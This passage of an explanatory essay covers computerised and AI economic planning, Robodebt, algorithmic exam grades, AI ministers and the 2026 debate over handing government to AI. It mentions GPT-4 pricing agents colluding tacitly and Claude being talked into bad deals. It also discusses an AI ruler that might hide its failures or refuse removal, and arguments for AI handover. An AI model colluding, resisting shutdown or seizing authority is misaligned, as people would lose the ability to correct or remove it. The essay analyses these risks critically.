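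Fixed costs are a different kind of obstacle. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a plane and a crew whether it carries ten passengers or a hundred, and planners can't schedule half a flight. Linear programming assumes that they can scale everything up or down smoothly. Once a plan includes many yes-or-no decisions, no known method is guaranteed to find the best plan in a reasonable time. Shalizi pointed out that markets don't solve this problem either, since industries with high fixed costs tend toward monopoly. Planners would have to settle for a plan that is good but not necessarily the best, as airlines do with their timetables.

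A more modest kind of planning was easy to compute even before these advances. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), Samothrakis proposed supplying people with basic goods directly and leaving the rest of the economy to the market. Every night a program would revise the plan using new figures from factories and households. Ordinary computers could handle 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. He scored a plan by its worst result, so if one group got all the bread it was due but only 60 percent of the milk, the plan would score 0.6 however well everyone else did. He chose this objective himself, and he assumed that everyone involved would find it in their interest to cooperate.

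### Planning inside companies

Large companies already plan on a huge scale. In 1991 the economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Simon wrote that most of the picture would be green, because most people work inside organizations, where managers tell them what to do.

Walmart is the favorite example of people who think this shows planning can work. *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, makes this argument. Palladium explains what the company gains by sharing its data. If sales of lawn chairs suddenly rise in an ordinary market, the shop orders more chairs, the chair factory then orders more tubes and cushions, and the firms that make those parts learn of the change last, when the shelves may already be empty. Walmart lets suppliers see its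 sales and stocks, so they can all respond at once. This is a good solution to the collection problem, and the Soviet OGAS network was meant to do something similar.

But Walmart has a simple objective, profit, and it can compare its costs with prices that other buyers and sellers set. Customers who dislike its products and suppliers who dislike its terms can go elsewhere. A national planner would have none of these checks unless somebody built them in. A badly run company can also close without ruining the country.

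Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, think the market's ability to let products and businesses fail matters more than any ability to avoid mistakes. About 40 percent of new consumer products fail, and only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 survived five years. Markets waste a great deal, they argue, but losses force failing firms to stop. An AI planner would need an equally reliable way to notice and end its mistakes.

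Goodhart's law also applies to company planning. Amazon tracks how fast each warehouse worker scans items and automatically warns those who fall behind. Palladium links this system to unusually many serious injuries. Even though the scanner measures speed accurately, a company that rewards speed can get more injuries than it wanted.

### Reports from people with something to gain

Better technology makes some lies harder, such as the potato fraud in Ovruch, but people can still keep information out of an automated system. Chinese hospitals were supposed to report unusual pneumonia cases directly to the central health authorities through a national network. According to Palladium, when COVID-19 appeared, hospitals in Wuhan turned to local officials instead, and the officials hid the outbreak. The network was fast, but the people who had to enter the cases had reason to fear embarrassing their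 superiors.

Gmeiner and Harper expect an AI planner to make this worse. If the planner decides who gets materials, giving it false information may be the easiest way to get ahead. They compare this to drivers who put a mannequin in the passenger seat to use the carpool lane. Ambitious entrepreneurs would be especially tempted, because they would have few legal ways to try out their ideas. A false figure for one material would also cause errors in the plan for every product that uses it.

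They also think power would move from elected officials to programmers. A government might tell its planning system to preserve life, and programmers would have to turn that instruction into rules. Suppose a drug costing hundreds of thousands of dollars would give a dying patient two or three more months. The patient would get the drug under a rule to preserve life wherever possible, but under a rule to achieve the greatest improvement in health for the money, someone else would be treated instead. Officials would be responsible for the decision but might understand it only through the programmers' explanation. This is a strong argument, and it would still apply if the data were perfect.

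Factories and households would have AI too. A Soviet manager had to guess how much spare capacity he could hide, but with an AI system he could test thousands of false reports against a model of the planner. The system might also learn to cooperate with other firms' systems. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let AI agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

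The planner could use AI to catch such behavior, with the advantage of seeing everyone's records. Nobody knows which side would gain more, but anyone forecasting AI planning cannot assume that everyone else will behave as before once the planner has a much better computer.

### Whether a computer can discover a price

Followers of Mises and Hayek reply that even honest reports would not be enough. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* describes a bank manager who senses something wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She could not list every detail of his voice and posture that made her suspicious. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can increasingly capture this kind of knowledge from cameras, sensors and language. Cosmos Institute concedes that cars now drive themselves, though Polanyi considered driving a skill that instruction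 could not replace. But it maintains that driving is mostly physical, whereas the bank manager has to interpret another person's intentions.

The manager's judgment of loans is a weak example of what a planner's AI couldn't do. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero scored among the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. AI has improved a great deal since then. A planner's AI might well learn to match the manager's judgment, at least if it could be trained on many loans that succeeded and many that failed.

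The argument about discovery is better because it does not depend on AI's weaknesses. In 1979 Akio Morita, a founder of Sony, launched the Walkman although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People had never walked around listening to their own music, so they did not know they would like it. More surveys would have produced the same result, so Sony had to make the Walkman and sell it to find out.

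An AI planner could also make a small batch of an unlikely product, offer it in a few towns and see who bought it. Cockshott and Cottrell proposed something like this, an "innovation budget" that several rival agencies would hand out so that inventors had more than one chance of funding. Morita was himself an executive who used his authority to overrule colleagues, and his story shows that somebody has to be free to gamble against the evidence.

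Gmeiner and Harper doubt that a planner would leave such people alone. A system designed to keep the economy on plan would flag a new business as an anomaly, and officials would be inclined to shut it down. They also say that a planner without market prices could never find the "highest and best use" of a resource, meaning the use for which somebody would pay most. By that standard, a planner who gave scarce medicine to the sickest patients would have made a mistake if richer patients had offered more. The standard comes from the market, so any planner with another goal is bound to fail it.

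Some economists hope for a proof that no computer could do the planner's job. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) translated the basic ideas of Mises's economics into formal logic and used a proof checker to confirm that they are consistent. They want to prove next that the policymaker's problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve every case of it. Such a proof, if they find one, may not favor markets, since a procedure that fails in some cases can still be useful, and a market is not guaranteed to solve every case either.

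### Planners in simulated economies

Researchers have begun to test AI and computer planners, almost always in simulations. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in invented economies of 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner estimated demand with an error of about 3 percent and calculated how much each sector should produce. In both markets, firms adjusted their output as prices changed over ten rounds, but the second market had stronger protection against shortages.

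The program scored each economy on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. It used 25 random sets of weights to combine them, so that the result would not depend on a single view of what matters. Lower scores are better:

| Test | Planner | Market | Protected market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten initial economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
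| A hundred extra economies | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Essential needs unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner won in every economy and with every set of weights in the main test. A search for conditions in which it would lose found none, though the search took only 18 steps for each type of economy.

Fernández Salguero then explains why this does not show that planning works better. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no firm could move into them. Real businesses would notice that nobody was supplying a product. The planner had a rule for supplying essential goods first, while the markets had no emergency reserves or rationing. The planner also used information about which products each sector needed as inputs, which the firms did not. The program set the planner's violations of rights at zero in advance.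 It also counted all of the planner's output as available to consumers, including materials that other factories would have used up.

A separate test of false reporting was just as favorable to the program. People exaggerated their needs by 15 to 140 percent, and an auditor caught 91 percent of them. But the auditor already had a fairly accurate, tamper-proof estimate of what each person needed. Gosplan had no such estimate, and would have had much less trouble with its ministries if it had. The more reliable finding is that the program solved the production equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second.

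Other experiments have let an AI system learn a policy. The best known is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced in 2020 and published in *Science Advances* in 2022. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, and an AI planner set their income taxes. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error. The researchers trained the planner to maximize equality multiplied by total output. In the 2020 version, the planner scored 16 percent higher than a leading formula from tax economics.

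Multiplying equality by output is itself a political choice. If equality is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and output is 100, the score is 50. Raising equality to 0.8 while output falls to 70 gives a score of 56, so the planner would accept a 30 percent fall in production, a trade many voters would reject. The simulated workers also learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes.

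In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get the objective from people. Four players received unequal sums of money and chose how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among them. The researchers trained an AI system to design a rule that simulated players would vote for, then tested it with real people. A majority preferred it to standard rules, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to contributions. The AI's rule rewarded people for giving a large part of what they had, so a poor player who gave most of her money did better than a rich one who gave the same amount.

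This experiment comes closer than the others to letting the governed choose, but the researchers decided that winning votes should be the goal, and they warned that such a system could help a majority exploit a minority. The players could also try each rule within minutes and see exactly how much they earned under it, whereas voters on a national budget would wait years for the results and then disagree about what had caused them.

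More recent experiments use language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues had one model act as a planner and set income tax rates for up to 100 simulated workers. Other models played the workers, using profiles based on US census data. The planner found tax schedules that scored better than the standard formula on the researchers' measure of welfare. In one version the workers could vote for a new planner, which improved the results further. But real workers might respond to a tax differently from the simulated ones.

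For about a month in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude ran a real but very small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Employees talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The shop lost money. By December, newer models had mostly made the shop profitable, but customers could still persuade them to make bad deals.

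## Automated government and the dispute over rule by AI, 2015 to 2026

Mistakes by an automated system with legal force can do more harm than mistakes in a simulated tax or a small office shop, as Australia's government had already found out. In 2015 it announced a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it thought it had overpaid.

People on unemployment benefit had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the benefit fell as earnings rose. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Officials had compared the two records for years, and when they did not match, a member of staff investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. Staff handled about 20,000 cases a year this way. From 2016 a computer did most of the work, and at the peak the Department of Human Services sent about 20,000 letters a week.

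When people did not answer or could not find old payslips, the system filled the gap with a formula:

assumed earnings per fortnight = earnings for the year ÷ 26

Suppose that the benefit is $520 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The figures are simplified.) Maya has no job from July to December and correctly reports that she earned nothing. In January she starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, and she stops claiming. She earns $26,000 in the tax year, so the computer assumes $1,000 in every fortnight:

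| Maya's 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What the computer assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $520 | $70 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,760 | $910 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Maya owes nothing, but she gets a bill for $5,850, and many people also had to pay a 10 percent recovery fee. The formula is right only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Its errors tend to inflate debts, because people claim benefits in the weeks when they earn least, which is when an annual average overstates their income. Kantorovich's reassurance about picking the largest eggs from a big box does not help here, because checking more people produces more false debts.

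The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. Instead of staff needing evidence that a person owed money, the person now needed evidence that they did not. Sometimes this had to come from a casual job they had held several years earlier, for an employer that had since closed.

### Who ignored the warnings

In June 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people under Robodebt and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The government gave the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt an estimate that the scheme had cost over half a billion dollars more than it saved.

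Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the commission and reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her report covers the suicides of two young men who had been pursued for debts, and it names the people who could have stopped the scheme:

- Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left this out.
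- Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, knew that officials had first thought the scheme needed new legislation. Holmes found that he let Cabinet be misled because he did not ask why that advice had changed. He rejected the finding.
- Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, "did nothing of substance" when she learned of information pointing to the illegality.
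- Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so his rulings stayed unpublished and it went on using the formula. The government did not reappoint him.
- In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.

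The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case brought by Deanna Amato, a local government worker.

The computer lacked information that was in people's payslips and bank records, and department staff knew that it was missing. Soviet managers had lied to Gosplan, but this system could go wrong without anyone giving it false information. The budget already counted on the savings, and senior officials had careers to protect. Using a formula did not remove the influence of personal ambition, because people with ambitions still decided whether to keep using it.

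### England's exam grades in 2020

England canceled its school exams in 2020 because of COVID-19 and used a statistical model to assign A-level grades, which decide university places, but dropped the model's grades four days after publishing them. Teachers had submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the predictions to be generous, so it mostly used the rankings. Its model calculated each school's grades from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and then assigned those grades to pupils in rank order.

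If a school's record implies two As, eight Bs and ten Cs in mathematics, but its teachers think five pupils deserve an A, the pupils ranked third, fourth and fifth each get a B, however good their written work is. The model could not do this reliably for very small classes, so it used the teachers' more generous grades there. Private schools had more small classes, and their share of top grades rose more than twice as much as that of ordinary state schools.

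When the results came out on August 13, the model had lowered about 39 percent of the teachers' grades. Pupils demonstrated outside the education ministry, and their parents contacted members of Parliament. On August 17 the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade unless the model's was higher.

Ofqual had been right that teachers' predictions were too generous. Top A-level grades jumped from about a quarter of the total in 2019 to almost two-fifths, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places. The model had done fairly well at its objective of keeping national results in line with earlier years, but pupils objected to that objective because they thought a grade should reflect their own work. Nobody had asked them whether they would accept unfair individual grades to keep national results stable.

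These pupils had advantages that Robodebt's victims lacked. They all got their results on the same morning, they could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and most of the public sympathized with them. Benefit claimants received their letters one at a time, and many assumed the government must be right.

### AI ministers and AI-drafted laws

Neither system was what people now call AI. Officials began using language models soon after the models became popular. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The councilors were still responsible for the ordinance because they had voted for it, just as they would be for a law drafted by a lobbyist.

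Albania went further, at least in name. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people find documents on the government's website. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would gradually take over tenders and make public contracts "100 percent" free of corruption. The opposition called this unconstitutional. But the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister".

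Letting software award tenders could remove some chances for bribery, since a program has no relatives to favor. But people still have to write the criteria, choose the data and maintain the program. In December 2025 prosecutors ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that had built Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusation did not concern Diella's own decisions, but it shows that a bidder who could no longer bribe the minister might try to bribe the people behind the software.

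The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for using AI to make law. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to link federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services. AI would use these to track each law's effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. In June 2025 the government announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026.

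This is a good way to find two laws that contradict each other. The system's suggestions depend on what it is told to improve, such as business growth or the rights of migrant workers, who make up most of the country's labor force and cannot vote. The rulers choose that objective and approve the laws, as they did before. Both governments gave AI a visible position in the cabinet, but people kept the formal authority.

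### The case for handing over

In the autumn of 2026 a dispute broke out over handover, which means giving AI systems final authority over government rather than using them as advisers or tools. Scott Alexander, who had reviewed *Seeing Like a State* on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, defended handover that October in the essay *Against Against Handover*.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the essay's central distinction between successionists and handoverists. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if human interests suffer, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists want people to keep putting human interests first, but think that aligned AIs, whose goals match those interests, might serve them best by being in charge. Alexander finds this plausible.

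He describes five versions, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) understands him to prefer the last. If people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction, and he suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

The case for automated government is easiest to follow if the state is seen as a provider of services. Most people want safe streets and working hospitals but don't want to run them. If an AI provides them better than a ministry does, automating the ministry seems no stranger than automating a telephone exchange. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports a similar argument about driving. Supporters say that people should drive much less once statistics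 show that self-driving cars are safer, and that by the same reasoning it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse an AI that prevents disasters better than anyone else.

The driving example supports less than it seems to, because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes and anyone can count them. A state also decides who pays for the hospital, whether to allow abortion, and when to go to war. A better supplier would not settle people's disagreements about those questions. The comparison with airline pilots that Technocracy Inc.'s defenders liked has the same weakness, since passengers choose where they are going.

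Alexander's preferred version goes further than the service argument, because an AI that arranges the world as it sees fit also chooses the goals. This is the strong version of the technocratic claim, which Saint-Simon made for science in the 1810s. Alexander adds a condition that Saint-Simon never had to state, that people first confirm the ruler's goodness "to our own satisfaction". His version therefore depends on how people would confirm this and on who counts as "our".

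### Consent and permanent losers

Teslo, a scientist and writer, had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay in November. An employee of a large AI company told her that he would prefer something other than rule by a benevolent AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. He said it was still better than everyone dying. She found this way of thinking common.

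Her main objection applies even if the AI governs well. People would live, she writes, as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization whose direction was no longer theirs. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it. In the terms used for earlier governments, handover offers output legitimacy in place of input legitimacy. Even if people voted for handover, the vote would bind those who lost it and everyone born later. Losers tolerate an ordinary election partly because there will be another one.

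Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that rule by AI would be a problem even if the AI were good. He sees each person and each group as a coalition of competing wills. No settlement satisfies all of them, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers", and he thinks the losers would be right to resist. He concludes that no single force deserves authority over everyone.

The argument is good against a ruler that settles every question permanently, but weaker against one that mostly leaves people alone or lets different regions live by different rules. Human governments also produce losers, some of them permanent, but they have to keep dealing with those people. Sometimes the losers win later, as Americans who opposed segregation did after losing for most of a century.

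### Whether any other plan is stable

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also dislikes handover but does not think that disliking it is a plan. Every alternative he has seen seems to him worse or likely to collapse, except not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most company leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better answer, so they talk reassuringly about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will find one.

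Competition is one reason to expect the alternatives to fail. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon" and argues that organizations have succeeded for decades by going along with the machines, whatever their original aims. Suppose two companies use AI to run their factories, and one requires a manager to approve each decision. If the manager takes a day and adds nothing, that company loses business until it drops the requirement. Governments might also drop human approval if a rival's AI could plan a war in minutes.

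Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has offered an alternative in which developers would use AI to monitor AI, and trustworthy systems would stay far enough ahead of untrustworthy ones to contain them. Mowshowitz praises the attempt but points out that it requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak does not know how to set or enforce one. Barak thinks people will lose control if things continue as they are.

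Competition does not always force people to hand over decisions. Democracies kept elections and independent courts through the twentieth century although dictators could decide faster, and no nuclear power admits to letting a computer launch its missiles. These cases are only limited reassurance, because superintelligence could make delay a far greater disadvantage than it was then. Even if Mowshowitz is right, his argument shows that handover may be hard to avoid, not that it would be good. His one exception also shows how much depends on whether such a system is built, and the people who can still decide that may not have a choice afterwards.

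### What Amodei and OpenAI say

On November 25, 2026, Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also mentioned an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

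Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) adds that he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared such a handover to autocracy, which he thinks would be unjustified even if it made decisions more efficiently.

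He treated the automation of particular tasks as a separate issue. He thinks more autonomy in driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software is often desirable and would save many lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He would consider limits on AI that builds more powerful AI, and on uses that destroy jobs too quickly.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. In February, as Mills had reported, he told The New York Times that people will want AI to make the decisions where lives or safety are at stake. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Both statements fit the line he drew in November. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with that line,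 because it describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is governing. But he offered this as one possibility, and the systems' judgments might be derived from human values.

Commentators disagree about whether Amodei supports handover to AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that such support is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements, and doubts that the slide, which he dates to 2023, had full corporate approval. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also rejected handover. The evidence of support for handover is stronger for some Anthropic staff than for Amodei.

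OpenAI's leaders have opposed a gradual handover at least as firmly. Castro reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it a "terrible idea". In October, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he calls the industry's silent consensus, that AI will sideline humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and he urged his audience to reject it. Ball says in the published version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), that the views are his own.

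Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. The charge has some merit, since all these companies, including Anthropic, sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went beyond a slogan by saying there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A binding limit of that kind would come close to Mowshowitz's exception. It would also restrain OpenAI's own products, so the test will be whether the company accepts a specific numerical limit.

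### What the public thinks

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core jobs inside them. Others have repeated the figure, but it is one newcomer's impression and did not come from a survey.

Williams calls handover "extremely unpopular" with the general public. That is probably true of permanent rule by an AI, but few pollsters have asked about it directly. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community. People can oppose a data center because of their electricity bill, so the survey is weak evidence of their views on government by AI.

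In 2021 researchers at IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they favored reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. In Europe 51 percent of respondents were in favor, as were about two-thirds of those in Spain and three-quarters of those in China. About 60 percent of Americans and 69 percent of Britons were against.

The question predates ChatGPT, and it gives people an easy way to complain about politicians. Under the proposal, human members would also keep most of the seats in parliament, so they could outvote the algorithm and presumably abolish it. People can support giving an algorithm a few replaceable seats and still strongly oppose a ruler that nobody can remove.

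### How an AI would differ from past planners

Earlier planners failed partly for reasons that might not apply to a very capable AI. Neurath's representatives could compare only a few complete plans, and Frisch could interview only a handful of ministers. An AI could talk to every adult in a country for an hour, in their own language, and ask follow-up questions. It could explain what a new hospital would cost each of them, then ask again whether they want it. It would learn far more about people's wishes this way than from a vote every four years.

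An AI would also have no salary or promotion at stake. Soviet managers hid capacity to protect their bonuses, and Chinese officials hid births to protect their jobs. If an AI ran both the ministry and the factories, there would be nobody in between with a reason to deceive it. It could also revise a plan at once. China kept its one-child policy until 2016, long after passing the original targets, partly because officials had built careers and offices around the policy.

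Each advantage of an AI planner has a limit. People cannot report wishes they have not formed, as the Walkman showed, and in an hour of conversation a persuasive AI might create the wishes it was supposed to record. Citizens would still have reasons to exaggerate their needs if their answers determined what they got. An AI has no career, but it may have picked up other aims in training, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that it is benevolent. A misaligned human planner at least has familiar motives, and old age limits their time in power.

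Speed helps only if the system detects its mistakes. Robodebt sent out as many letters each week as had previously gone out in a year, and errors increased at the same rate.

Even perfect answers would not resolve conflicts of value. An AI that knew everything about Anna, Ben and Carla could break their voting cycle only by choosing how to weigh their wishes against each other. It might do this more fairly than a parliament. But telling Ben that the AI chose the weights is no better than telling him that a minister did, unless he can do something about the choice.

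The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, rejects the idea of an AI ruler. They argue that language models are a social technology that reorganizes relations among people, as a market or a bureaucracy does, and that seeing them as agents in the making is a category error. This describes Porto Alegre's ordinance well, since a councilor used a language model, trained on other people's writing, to produce a law for his colleagues. It fits less well with systems that carry out long projects by themselves. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026. But even an autonomous system has owners, and Farrell and Shalizi's argument draws attention to them.

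### Adviser, delegate or ruler

The word "handover" covers arrangements that differ mainly in how people could get out of them:

| Role | What the AI decides | Nearest example | How people can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Nothing formally | The UAE's advisory cabinet member | Ignore the advice |
| Bounded delegate | One kind of decision, under a goal set by law | Diella as Rama described it | Appeal a decision, change the goal or end the arrangement |
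| Ruler | Everything, including its own goals | Alexander's "God" | Only with its consent |

An AI adviser can come to rule without anyone agreeing to it, even though advising looks like the safest role for an AI and people would still hold the offices. A minister who cannot follow the AI's reasoning, and who has seen it proved right a hundred times, will sign what it recommends. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that in five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

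A delegate has to be independent enough to do its job. An AI that awards contracts would be of little use if politicians could overrule it whenever a friend lost a bid. Central banks show that a legislature can give up day-to-day control and keep the power to change the goal. The same design could suit an AI wherever the goal is narrow and outsiders can check the results. Robodebt also had a narrow goal, but the department that ran it controlled the evidence, so a delegate also needs courts and auditors that do not report to it.

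A simple calculation shows why the power to dismiss matters so much. Suppose that an AI government has a 90 percent chance of being good, in which case it improves life by 10 points a year compared with human government. There is a 10 percent chance that it is bad. The table gives the expected gain over 50 years if people can never remove it, and if they can return to human government after one bad year:

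| | Permanent | Removable after a year |
|---|---|---|
| A bad AI costs 30 points a year | 450 − 150 = 300 | 450 − 3 = 447 |
| A bad AI costs 1,000 points a year | 450 − 5,000 = −4,550 | 450 − 100 = 350 |

If the worst case is mild, even permanent rule by the AI looks worthwhile. If the worst case is terrible, the same AI with the same odds is a disastrous gamble when it is permanent but a good one when it can be removed. The numbers are invented, and the right-hand column applies only if people notice the problem within a year and the AI then leaves. An AI clever enough to govern might be able to hide the problem or refuse to go, and then the left-hand column would apply. A fixed term written into law has the same weakness, because somebody has to enforce it when the term ends.

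In the past, governments could seldom ignore the public completely, because they needed its labor. Tanzanian villagers were slow to cooperate, and Chile's truck owners nearly brought the country to a standstill. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a world in which AI and robots do the work and the fighting. Production and military strength would no longer depend on the population, so whoever controlled the machines would have little reason to maintain schools, welfare or democracy. He presents this as an unlikely extreme and is thinking of a human elite, asking "who controls those who control the AI", but a strike would be just as ineffective against an AI ruler.

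Dismissing an AI government also requires people who can take over. New York's fire department lost the ability to modify even RAND's old program, which only advised on firehouses. A country that wanted to keep the option of dismissal would have to go on training judges, engineers and tax officials for jobs the AI was already doing better, and pay them for years even though it might never need them.
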